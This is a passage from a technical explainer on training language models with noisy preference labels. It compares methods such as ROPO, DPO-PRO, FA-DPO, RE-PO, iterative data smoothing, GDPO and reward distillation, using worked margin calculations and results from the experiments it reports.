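ROPO also discards pairs, alternating between training and removing a fixed share of the data with the highest loss, usually 20%. Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss is poorly suited to this filtering. They prove that, with 30% of labels flipped and true preferences of 60%, a flipped pair is guaranteed to have a higher DPO loss than a clean one only if the model's predictions are within four percentage points of the best attainable ones. For the loss σ(−m), being within 50 points is enough.

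The comparison shows less than it seems to. In this example, a prediction within four points of DPO's best (54%) or within 50 points of σ(−m)'s best (100%) just means that the model ranks the pair correctly. Both losses also fall steadily as the margin rises, so for a given model they put the pairs in the same order. Training with ROPO did make a difference, however. On Reddit summaries with deliberately flipped labels, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth with the highest loss after training with ROPO, against about 34% after training with DPO. The ROPO-trained model's margins must have separated flipped pairs better. Even so, 40% of the pairs it would discard had not been flipped.

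Discarding a pair also discards its prompt. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might drop because the pair is mislabelled. ROPO therefore generates new responses to each discarded prompt, pairs them with the original two, treats the originals as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

### Training against the worst case

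Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst dataset within some distance of the real one. Dr. DPO applies this idea to DPO and, according to Zhang and colleagues, adds a parameter that balances the importance of pairs. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods of this type make training too cautious because they guard against changes in everything, including prompts and responses that rarely occur. They add that the worst case is usually too hard to compute without approximations.

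Their own method, DPO-PRO, lets only the preference rate vary. If the estimated rate for a pair is q, the worst case shifts it by √(ρq(1 − q)) away from the response the model currently favours, where ρ sets the degree of caution. If q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.25, the shift is 0.2, so a model that already favours the right response trains towards 0.6, which gives a margin of 0.41 instead of 1.39. With the same ρ, the shift is large enough to cross one half for any q between about 0.28 and 0.72, so the best margin is zero and the method treats the pair as a tie.

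With hard labels, though, q is 0 or 1, so the shift is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. It therefore offers no protection on the most common kind of preference data. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first if more robustness is needed. With a smoothed label of 0.9 and ρ = 0.25, the target falls to 0.75 once the model agrees with the label, the same target as cDPO with ε = 0.25. DPO-PRO then treats every pair the same way again, whether the label is wrong, the comparison is difficult, or the preference is unpopular.

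### Separating flips from minority votes

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and 10% of labels are flipped. Correctly recorded votes for B make up 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of all labels, and flipped votes for A make up 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, so only about a fifth of the labels that go against the majority are errors. If 99% of people prefer A, the figures are 0.9% and 9.9%, and over nine-tenths of these labels are errors.

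A contrary label is therefore good evidence of a mistake on an obvious pair but not on a close one. A method that discards every label the model disagrees with would turn a 70-to-30 split into a unanimous one. Because these methods use the model's margin to find bad labels, they need the margin to be well calibrated, and an overfitted model's margin isn't. If overfitting inflates the margin in the first case from 0.85 to 5, the calculated chance that a vote for B is a flip rises from 21% to 94%.

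Two recent methods look for further evidence, one in the content of the pair and the other in the record of the annotator.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), uses the averaged-probabilities loss with a separate flip rate ε for each pair, which it predicts by logistic regression. The regression's inputs are the two responses' average and absolute difference on three measures: length, log-probability under the model, and DPO's implicit reward. Long or surprising responses are harder to judge, so their labels may be wrong more often. Training alternates between the regression and the language model.

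If the predicted ε is one half, the pair has no effect. Above one half, the push reverses and the model trains on the opposite of the recorded label, which no method with a single flip rate below one half can do. At a margin of zero, for example, the push is 0.3 when ε is 0.2 and −0.3 when ε is 0.8.

The reversal is useful if the predicted rate is right, but that can't be established from preference labels alone. If annotators choose A on 62% of some type of pair, the true rate could be 62% with no flips, 70% with a fifth of the labels flipped, or even 30% with four-fifths flipped. All three fit the data equally well, so choosing between them depends on the assumed form of the two models. Xu and colleagues prove two results, but each assumes what the other is meant to establish. The language model reaches the same optimum as on clean data if the flip rates are correct, and the flip rates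 converge quickly if the language model's preferences are correct.

One remedy is a warm-up, in which the regression learns from the language model's early predictions, made before the language model overfits. With a fifth of the labels flipped in a version of Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy was 77% to 85% without a warm-up and 97% to 99% with one.

The planted errors suit the method well. Xu and colleagues generated a random logistic rule on features of the pairs and flipped every pair to which it gave a probability above 0.8. This concentrates the wrong labels in recognisable types of pair, a pattern the regression can learn, whereas it would have nothing to learn from flips scattered at random. Its predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the planted ones, even though it was limited to length features in these runs so that it could not match the rule perfectly. At a flip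 rate of 40%, a small model trained with FA-DPO still ranked 71% of clean UltraFeedback pairs correctly, while every competing method was near 50%.

A real bias towards long answers would also be harder to detect than the planted rule, because the regression's inputs include how much the two lengths differ but not whether the annotator chose the longer response. If the error rate is 60% when the better answer is much shorter and 7% when it is much longer, the regression can only estimate a single rate for both cases.

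### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use expectation-maximisation, a standard way of estimating hidden quantities by alternating between two steps. Here the hidden quantity is whether each label is correct. Let η be the annotator's reliability, the probability that one of their labels is right. The first step computes the probability that a particular label is correct:

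w = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)].

The log-odds of w are the margin plus the log-odds of η. With η = 0.9, w is 0.9 at a margin of zero, 0.99 at a margin of 2.2 and 0.5 at −2.2. The second step trains the model with w as a soft target and sets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues do both steps on every batch and move η only a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

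According to the RE-PO paper, w approaches zero for a noisy label and the loss "flips the optimization direction toward the true preference". The formula doesn't support this when the annotator's reliability η is above one half. The log-odds of η are then positive, so the target w is always a little above the model's current prediction. At a margin of −5 with η = 0.9, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.007 and the target is 0.057, so the loss still pushes the model weakly toward the recorded label. When w is recomputed on every batch, the gradient is identical to that of the averaged-probabilities loss with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO therefore corrects a wrong label only when other pairs outweigh it, and like the averaged-probabilities loss, it sets no finite target for the margin.

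To combine RE-PO with other losses, Cao and colleagues define the probability of a preference as σ(loss on the reversed label − loss on the recorded label). For IPO this difference is 2h/β, so the resulting loss is logistic in h and no longer has a finite target. At β = 0.1 it has the same form as DPO with β = 20. Cao and colleagues note that the new objective can differ from the original for losses like IPO. A gain from adding RE-PO to IPO is therefore not evidence about finite targets.

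When the data identifies the annotators, RE-PO can use information that the other methods lack. On MultiPref, it estimated high reliability for most of the 227 annotators and much lower reliability for a sizeable minority. In a test with deliberately added noise, where GPT-4o's labels were treated as correct, its estimates closely matched the true reliability of two simulated annotators, one of whom became steadily less reliable. The theory behind RE-PO requires a perfectly calibrated model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable, and they start from models that already follow instructions well. With DPO, however, every margin starts at zero regardless of the starting model's quality, so each label's first w equals the initial η.

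A low reliability score can also reflect unusual taste. If an annotator disagrees with the model on 40% of the pairs where the model gives its choice a 90% chance, RE-PO estimates η at 0.625 and gives each dissenting label a w of about 0.16. These scores are the same whether the annotator carelessly flips 37.5% of labels or consistently prefers short answers when most people like long ones. Distinguishing the two would require repeat labels from the same annotators.

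### Learning the weights

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026) trains a small network to weight each pair's DPO loss, instead of deriving the weight from a noise model. The network takes the pair's margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards as input, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1.

In principle, weighting the labels can undo the effect of flips. If flips lower a 90% preference to 74%, labels for the majority response need about 3.2 times the weight of the others to bring the best margin back from 1.05 to 2.20. But this works only when a pair, or a group of similar pairs, has labels on both sides. For an isolated pair with one label, a smaller weight slows training without changing its end result.

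The weighting network also needs a training signal. Clean labels are scarce, so the method uses consistency instead: the language model should prefer the same response after a prompt is translated from English into Chinese and back. At each step, the method makes a trial update to the language model and measures how well the model's preferences on the translated prompts match its own confident preferences on the originals. The weighting network then learns to give more weight to pairs whose updates improve that match.

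The average weights come from experiments in which some preference labels were deliberately flipped in Reddit summaries and in Anthropic's dialogues. The last column, calculated from those averages, is the share of the total weight that still falls on flipped pairs.

| Data | Flip rate | Weight, clean pairs | Weight, flipped pairs | Flipped share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
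| Summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| Dialogues | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Dialogues | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Dialogues | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

The weighting halves the effective noise on summaries with 20% of labels flipped, but does almost nothing on dialogues with 40% flipped. The researchers suggest that one pass through the data may be too short to separate correctly labelled pairs from mislabelled ones.

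Consistency is also a poor test of whether a label is correct. A model that has learned to prefer long answers will prefer the same long answer after the prompt is translated, so the network will learn to treat the pairs that taught the model this preference as reliable. Using clean labels as the signal instead sometimes improved the results and sometimes made them worse. The researchers think their clean set may have been too small to represent people's preferences as a whole.

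### Filtering with a second reward model

A reward model that filters its own training data tends to keep the labels that agree with its mistakes, and training on them reinforces those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues address this in *Two Minds Better Than One* by training two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. Zhang and colleagues also sort the data by margin at the start of every pass, from clear preferences to close ones, to keep the two models at a similar level.

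Their comparisons support the worry about self-filtering. With 40% of labels flipped, a single model that filtered its own batches scored 67.6% on RewardBench, while a model trained in the same order without filtering scored 71.5%. Two models filtering for each other scored 74.4%. The ranking was the same when no labels were deliberately flipped. Averaging two separately trained reward models did not give the same benefit, so the gain comes from the models filtering for each other, not just from having two of them.

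The exchange improves detection only modestly. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. Discarding all of those pairs would lower the flip rate in the remaining data from 40% to about 11%, or 15% with the ordinary model, but would also remove clean pairs amounting to about 7% of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues discard only 20% to 30% of the data, and suggest first estimating the noise by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5%.

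Two models can filter out each other's accidental mistakes but not the ones they share. If both are trained on labels from annotators who favour long answers, the pairs one model selects will also pass the other's filter. Using reward models from different families may reduce the number of shared mistakes, but the models are still trained on the same labels.

This filter also removes some difficult pairs. Zhang and colleagues treat pairs with a fluctuating loss as noise, and their policy results give a practical reason to leave such pairs out. But some of these pairs are hard for people to judge, and many of their labels may be correct.

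PerpCorrect finds and corrects suspect labels using the difference in perplexity between the two responses, where perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Selective DPO uses validation loss to remove pairs that are too difficult for the given model, whether or not their labels are right.

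## Soft labels set pair by pair

Uniform smoothing gives an obvious choice and a near-tie the same target margin. Filtering and weighting do treat pairs differently, but mostly by changing how much each hard label counts. Developers can instead give each pair its own soft target, such as 0.95 for a clear preference and 0.55 for a close one. To set these targets, they need a number for each pair that is more reliable than the label it replaces.

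### Where the targets come from

The most direct way to set a soft label is to have several people judge the pair and use the share who preferred the first response as the target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* defines soft labels this way, as estimates of the true preference rate. However, collecting several votes per pair is expensive, and a single vote gives only a hard label.

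Many projects already ask annotators how strong each preference is, so using these ratings requires little extra data collection. They need to be converted to probabilities carefully, since "much better" doesn't mean 99%. One way is to collect second labels for some pairs at each strength rating and use the rate of agreement as the target. In the three-day retest described earlier, people repeated 74% of their strong choices and 59% of their slight ones, which correspond to margins of only 1.05 and 0.36.

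An AI judge can supply a probability directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used Google's PaLM 2-L as the judge. The model read a prompt and two responses, followed by words such as "The more preferable output is:". The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)" as the next words, then averaged the result over both orders of the responses. If the judge gives a response 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the target is 0.75. On the original Reddit and Anthropic pairs, these labels clustered between 0.95 and 1, close to hard labels. The researchers built new, more closely matched pairs to get a wider spread.

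Another option is to prompt the judge in several ways and combine its judgements, either by averaging or by majority vote. In *AURORA* (2025), which labels individual steps of reasoning rather than preference pairs, averaging gave more accurate labels than a majority vote.

The remaining sources of soft labels are reward models, either an ensemble trained beforehand or the model still in training. Their predictions for a pair use information from other pairs, which that pair's own label doesn't contain.

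### A four-to-one vote

Suppose five people judge a pair of responses and four prefer response A. The table compares four ways to use their votes. The last column gives the expected loss on a sixth person's vote once the margin has converged, assuming a true preference rate of 0.8.

| Treatment | Target | Final margin | Push at m = 0 | Loss on a sixth vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority as a hard label | 1 | No limit | 0.50 | No limit |
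| Majority, smoothed with ε = 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 0.545 |
| Vote share | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 0.500 |
| Vote share with one vote added to each side | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.520 |

If the vote had been three to two, uniform smoothing would still have aimed for 2.20, while the vote share would have given 0.41.

Storing the five votes as five hard-label records gives the same average loss as storing one record with a target of 0.8. Using vote shares as targets therefore helps only developers who would otherwise keep just the majority label.

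A share estimated from only five votes is also imprecise. If the true rate is 0.8, the standard error is 0.18, and about one such pair in three will be unanimous and get a hard label. Adding one imaginary vote to each side prevents hard labels. The resulting share is the best guess if every preference rate was equally likely beforehand, and it gives a margin of 1.79 for five unanimous votes and 0.69 for a single vote. The 4-to-1 pair does slightly worse with the added votes because the table is calculated as if the raw share were exactly right.

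Vote shares still contain flipped votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* suggests replacing a share p with (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) when the flip rate ε is known. If the votes already include the flips, this formula applies the noise a second time. At ε = 0.1, it lowers a target of 0.8 to 0.74, whereas undoing the flips would raise it to 0.875.

### Letting the model revise its own labels

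Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, needs no extra votes and no judge. A reward model trains for one pass on the recorded hard labels. Each label then moves part of the way towards the model's prediction for that pair:

new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × σ(m),

where b is a fixed fraction, 0.7 in the language-model experiments. The model trains for another pass on the new labels, and the two steps repeat.

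For example, after the first pass, the model might give the recorded preference a probability of 0.7 in one pair and 0.3 in another, whose label is flipped. If these predictions stay the same, the soft labels change as follows.

| Training pass | Label, first pair | Label, flipped pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

By the third pass, the flipped pair's label favours the other response. This correction works only if the model did not memorise the pair during the first pass. If the model already gave the flipped label a probability of 0.95, the new label would be 0.965 and later passes would reinforce the mistake.

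The method also reduces the influence of rare comparisons. The margin between two options moves faster when the data contains more comparisons of them, but the labels move at the same speed for every pair. The label of a rare comparison therefore reaches the model's prediction before the margin has moved far, and the loss then stops changing the margin. In the three-option example, option 3's single lucky win barely raises its score.

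For an isolated pair with one label and small training steps, the margin rises and the label falls, both in proportion to the gap between the label and the prediction. If the margin m moves k times as fast as the label, both stop when m = k(1 − σ(m)). The final margin is 0.05 for k = 0.1, 0.40 for k = 1, 1.63 for k = 10 and 3.36 for k = 100. The target is finite, but it depends on the ratio of the two training speeds rather than on an estimate of the noise.

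### Why the preferences can fade

Zhu and colleagues analyze pairs with votes on both sides and prove that the scores and labels stop changing only at a tie, with equal scores and a label of one half. The model first learns the 4-to-1 preference and then slowly loses it. When the label has fallen from 1 to 0.75, the predicted preference has fallen from 80% to 65%. The method would erase every preference in the dataset if left running, so it needs a stopping point, as ordinary training does.

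The guarantee that frequently compared pairs are learned correctly applies only to runs in which the labels have hardly changed. With b = 0.7, one pass moves the labels most of the way to the prediction, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the language-model experiments.

The proof also differs from the algorithm it describes, because it gives all the votes on a pair one shared label. The label on a vote for the less popular response therefore moves towards the predicted probability of the popular one. In the printed algorithm, each comparison has its own label, which moves towards the prediction for that comparison. Once every label equals its prediction, the gradient is zero whatever the scores are. The margin for the 4-to-1 pair would then settle somewhere between 0 and 1.39, depending on the training speeds, instead of shrinking to zero.

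Zhu and colleagues tried a second version that keeps the hard labels and weights each pair by how strongly the model's prediction favors its label, ignoring pairs where the prediction favors the other response. Training with this version can settle at the true scores, but in preliminary tests it overfitted and did worse. This suggests that where training can settle is a poor guide to results with few labels and many parameters.

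### Tests on Anthropic's dialogues

The first test used 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options. The expected loss of the ordinary scores began to rise during training, while the loss under iterative data smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. Zhu and colleagues used only one random seed.

The language-model test used the gold-labelled Anthropic dialogues described earlier. Ordinary reward models of three sizes, from 125 million to 3 billion parameters, overfitted to this data after one or two passes. With iterative data smoothing, test loss fell steadily at all three sizes over the four or five passes shown. Larger models improved more after the first pass, perhaps because their predictions made better labels.

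They then used reinforcement learning to tune a 125-million-parameter policy against each method's best checkpoint. Gold reward began to fall after a few thousand steps for the policy tuned against the ordinary reward model, but kept rising for the other policy. The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so it did little to keep the policies from drifting from their starting point.

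These results are good evidence that a model can train for longer with this method than with ordinary training before it overfits, but two features of the experiment favour the method. Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each pass, because a bad set of labels could damage the model. This alone would stop the loss from climbing far. The ordinary runs' rising losses suggest that they continued from their latest weights, so the soft labels may not explain the whole difference.

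The noise also came only from the gold model's random draws, so the only flipped labels were on pairs the gold model scored as nearly equal. The experiment did not include careless annotators or a bias shared by annotators, and the method cannot correct for a shared bias.

### Staying near the starting model

A reward model that starts with equal scores for all responses will stay near a tie on rarely compared pairs under iterative data smoothing. A language model, however, already assigns higher probability to some responses before preference tuning, often for good reasons. POWER-DL, the method in *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), uses labels that change during training to keep those initial preferences where there is little data.

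The paper proves that such protection is sometimes necessary, using a three-option problem in which the starting policy is already the best available. Training makes that policy clearly worse with a probability of at least 10%, because a good option loses its few comparisons by chance. The result covers DPO at any β and IPO at β up to 1, so a finite target like IPO's doesn't prevent this kind of damage.

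At each step, the method calculates the label that would make the push on a pair zero, then moves the current label part of the way there. For a pair with a recorded preference rate of q, that label is

[σ(m) − (1 − q)] / (2q − 1).

When the model has learned the 4-to-1 preference correctly, σ(m) is 0.8 and the formula gives 1. The label was already 1, so it stays the same and the preference doesn't weaken. For a pair with one label, q is 1 and the formula gives σ(m), which is the rule in iterative data smoothing. In that case, the two methods differ mainly in where the margin starts.

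Suppose the starting model gives response C a 90% chance of beating A, but the only label favours A. With a hard label, training would eventually reverse the order. With a soft label that moves at the same speed as the margin, C's margin falls from 2.2 to 1.4 and stops, so the model still gives C an 80% chance. The model would also keep preferring C if the label were right. A developer therefore has to set the speed of the labels according to whether the starting model or the data is more trustworthy.

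Adding moving labels to POWER, which already includes other safeguards, raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points across four set-ups with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, rose by 1.3 to 3.5 points. No errors were deliberately added to the training data in these comparisons, so the gains don't show how well moving labels protect against flipped preferences.

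### Ten reward models vote

A developer can also estimate each pair's strength before training the final model. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, researchers at Fudan University and Hikvision trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their margins on every pair. The average was 0.003 for a pair in which both responses ask what kind of running routine the user wants help with. It was 9.16 for a pair in which the user asks for a singer's home address and the annotator preferred a refusal. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

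GPT-4 relabelled pairs from the validation set as a check on these estimates. It agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% among those with margins near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest margins.

The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on either of the next two were about 50% accurate. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful.

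That improvement is weaker evidence of labeling mistakes than it seems. The ensemble picks out pairs that contradict most of the data, and the validation set comes from the same source, so a model trained only on those pairs would do badly on it even if every label were an honest minority view. GPT-4's judgments are more independent, though its preferences may resemble the majority's.

Soft labels had almost no effect on pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles of preference strength, where the responses were nearly equal, but helped considerably on the strongest tenth. With hard labels, the training loss on those pairs quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose, apparently because the model had found superficial patterns that separated the responses. Soft labels kept the training loss from collapsing and improved accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues similarly found that reward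 models memorise strong preferences most.

The researchers also tested an adaptive margin, which requires a larger reward gap on stronger pairs. The printed formula puts the strength outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so it presumably belongs inside. With the strength inside, the push is σ(strength − m), where m is the current reward gap. When m is 2, the push is 0.95 for a pair of strength 5 and 0.02 for a pair of strength −2. The adaptive margin thus gives suspect pairs little weight, but it has no finite stopping point and drives the responses in strong pairs further apart.

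Full training runs covered an ordinary reward model and four variants. One variant flipped suspect labels, one used adaptive margins, one did both, and one combined adaptive margins with smoothed labels for pairs of negative strength. On the original validation labels, the ordinary model and the margin-only model did best, peaking at around 4,500 steps before declining. On GPT-4's labels, and on those where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed, the accuracy of these two models fluctuated, and the three variants with corrected labels did better overall. If GPT-4's labels are closer to the truth, a developer who checked only the original labels would have chosen a model that had fitted the noise in those labels.

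The difference also appeared in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Late in training, policies tuned against the ordinary and margin-only reward models moved away from the reference policy quickly and erratically, while the other three drifted at a steady rate. GPT-4 judged the policies from all four variants clearly better than the ordinary model's policy on harmful prompts and somewhat better on helpful ones. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so small differences among the variants are unreliable.

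### Soft labels without a finite target

Giving a pair a soft label doesn't necessarily give its margin a stopping point. Geometric DPO (GDPO), the method in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, uses the label to scale the margin instead. It replaces the preferred response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, using weights p and 1 − p, and does the reverse for the other response. Taking logarithms gives the loss

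−log σ((2p − 1)βh).

The value of 2p − 1 is 1 for a hard label, which makes GDPO the same as DPO, and zero for an even split, so that the pair has no effect. The table gives the push on the margin for the 4-to-1 pair.

| Margin | Hard label | Target of 0.8 | GDPO, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.19 | 0.03 |

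GDPO's gradient starts at the same size as the soft target's but never reaches zero, and above a margin of about 2 it is larger than DPO's. GDPO gives close pairs less weight at first, but it doesn't limit how confident the model can eventually become about them.

The researchers consider this an advantage for generating text. Their cDPO models, trained with each pair's own soft label as the target, predicted the AI judge's preferences best on average. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on pairs like those in training to 61.6% on pairs that included GPT-4's answers. But when the judge compared the models' day-to-day plans with PaLM 2-L's, the win rate was 76.0% for cDPO, 83.2% for DPO and 85.5% for GDPO.

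Their explanation is the mismatch mentioned earlier between predicting preferences and producing good answers. In a test with 100 possible actions, the policy multiplied each action's frequency in the data by e^reward. The soft-target loss recovered the reward differences accurately, but they were too small to outweigh the frequency of a poor action, whereas GDPO favoured better actions. Lowering β would also magnify the effect of accurate rewards, so the result may depend as much on how far each policy moved as on soft labels. The comparison also depends on tuning, since the best β on the planning task was 0.3 for GDPO and 0.1 for DPO.

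### Copying a reward model's margins

Reward distillation uses a reward model's scores as finite targets for the policy. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, minimise

(βh − [r(first) − r(second)])²,

where r is the reward model's score. If the reward model gives the 4-to-1 pair a margin of 1.39, h should reach 13.9 at β = 0.1 and then stop. The policy never sees the original label, so the method also works on pairs that nobody has compared. The developer computes the scores once, in advance, and the rest of the training is nearly the same as for DPO.

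An overfitted reward model passes on its inflated margins. If it gives the pair a margin of 5, the target for h is 50. To guard against this, Fisch and colleagues propose a cautious version that seeks the policy with the greatest improvement under the least favourable of a family of plausible reward models. When the models disagree about which response is better, raising the probability of either one scores worse under some of them, which favours a policy that stays near its starting point. Fisch and colleagues show that this amounts to adding a KL penalty to the distillation loss. Their methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO with unbiased preference data, and significantly better with biased data.

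### Cohere's mixture of targets

Cohere's *Command A* describes a reward model trained on soft labels from several sources. For the high-quality pairs in the second training stage, the targets come from the strength of human preferences or from ensembles of reward models, or are fixed at 0.999 for the most reliable preferences and 0.5 for reliable ties. When an ensemble's label conflicts with the human annotation, the pair goes to the first stage, along with the lower-quality pairs that an ensemble has relabelled.

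The two fixed targets, 0.999 and 0.5, have very different effects. A target of 0.999 corresponds to a margin of 6.9. At a margin of 5, it pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.006, compared with 0.007 for a hard label, so it acts almost like a hard label. A target of 0.5 makes use of tied pairs, which many developers discard. If the reward model has learned to favour length and gives the longer response in a tied pair a margin of 2, the 0.5 target pushes that margin down with a strength of 0.38, whereas GDPO would ignore the pair.

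The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench. Cohere doesn't report a matching run with hard labels, so we can't tell how much the soft labels contributed to that score. Soft labels didn't prevent the collapse on a second pass, which isn't surprising if many targets were close to 1. A model can also memorise a soft target as easily as a hard one.

*Command A* credits an earlier Apple report for this kind of loss. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar preference loss that uses grades for single responses as additional regularisation.

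### When the teacher is wrong

All of these methods except vote shares and reported strengths use a model as a teacher, which can replace scattered errors with consistent ones. In the earlier example of annotators who favour long answers, 60% of labels were wrong on the quarter of pairs where the better answer was much shorter, and the average error rate was 20%. Suppose a reward model perfectly learns the majority preference in each group of pairs, and a developer uses it to relabel the data. The errors elsewhere disappear, but every label in the biased quarter is now wrong, so the average error rate rises to 25%.

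Relabelling also makes the problem harder to see. The original annotators contradicted one another on the short answers, and a developer who looked at those pairs could have noticed. After relabelling, the labels are consistent, and a new model trained on them will score well on held-out pairs relabelled by the same teacher. Keeping the teacher's probabilities instead of converting them to hard labels does less damage. The targets on those pairs would then favour the worse response with a probability of 0.6, a margin of only 0.41, and a developer could still see that the preference was weak.

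An independent teacher is less likely to share the student's mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests this on mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on its own solutions, keeping only those that matched a chosen answer. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 1.5 points when that answer was the model's own most common one, 4.5 points when it was the consensus of other models, and 5.5 points when it was the true answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, and different models' mistakes in mathematics may overlap less than their tastes in writing. The ordering is still evidence against letting a model set its own labels when other teachers are available.

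By that standard, several of the teachers in this section are not very independent. The ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* were trained on the same labels they were used to assess, so a mistake they had all memorised would look like a strong preference. Using held-out predictions as targets would avoid this, but it wouldn't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset. In the GDPO experiments, PaLM 2-L both supplied the training labels and evaluated the trained policies, so a policy that had learned PaLM 2-L's quirks from the labels would also have scored better in the evaluation.

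The objection also applies to human labels, since a hard label from a biased annotator is no better than a soft one from a biased model. But relabelling loses the original evidence. Developers can still check the teacher if they keep the human labels alongside the new targets and hold out a set that no model has relabelled. The most informative pairs to send to an expert are those where the teacher confidently contradicts several annotators, because either the annotators share a mistake or the teacher is wrong.

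## How the losses compare in language-model experiments

Few experiments train DPO, IPO, cDPO and robust DPO on the same data with the same known label errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* includes this comparison as a baseline for its own method, which uses learned weights. IPO and cDPO, which have finite targets, did worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate, while robust DPO, which has no finite target, did better.

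### Four losses on the same flipped labels

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B for one pass on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and, separately, on about 152,000 pairs of Anthropic dialogues. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random, using the same flips for every loss. Each tuned model then answered 800 test prompts, and GPT-5.1 compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the same labels. GPT-5.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

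Win rates alone are misleading here because ties are common. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, IPO won 10% of its comparisons with DPO, lost 51.5% and tied the other 38.5%. The table therefore gives the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, and zero means a method did as well as DPO.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogues, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
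| IPO | −42 | −29 | −13 | −34 | −23 | −11 |
| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| Robust DPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44 | +52 | +37 | +40 | +44 | +24 |
| Learned weights | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

With 800 prompts, each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so random variation in the choice of prompts can't explain why IPO and cDPO lost. But each model comes from a single training run, and the study has no condition without planted flips.

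The learned-weight method's lead over Dr. DPO is less secure. The language model trains on all the pairs, but the weighting network's consistency signal comes only from pairs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose 0.6 as the best compromise across these same results. At a threshold of 0.7, the method's figure for summaries with 20% flips drops from 48 to 34, which is below Dr. DPO's.

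### How far each loss lets the policy move

A simple calculation reproduces much of this ranking. Suppose people always prefer the better response and the model can learn only one feature, which every pair shares. For each loss, the table gives the margin on that feature at which the effects of the correct and flipped labels balance.

| Flip rate | IPO | cDPO, ε = flip rate | DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
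| 20% | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.39 | No limit |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.85 | No limit |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 | No limit |

cDPO's margins are low because smoothing acts like a second round of flips on top of the real ones. At 40%, with β = 0.1, the log-ratio gap h would reach only about 1 under either IPO or cDPO, and 4 under DPO. Policies that stay so close to the same reference policy should give similar answers, and ties did become more common as the noise increased. On summaries, cDPO tied with DPO in 50% of comparisons at a flip rate of 20% and in 63% at a flip rate of 40%. IPO's deficit also shrank roughly in line with the gap between its margin and DPO's, which falls from 1.09 to 0.65 to 0.31.

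The ranking may therefore reflect how much each loss lets the policy learn from all the labels, rather than how well it resists the wrong ones. This is a conjecture, since the researchers report neither h nor the divergence from the reference policy, but it is plausible because they used β = 0.1 for every loss. A fairer test would lower β for IPO and cDPO until their policies moved as far from the reference policy as DPO's, and then compare the answers.

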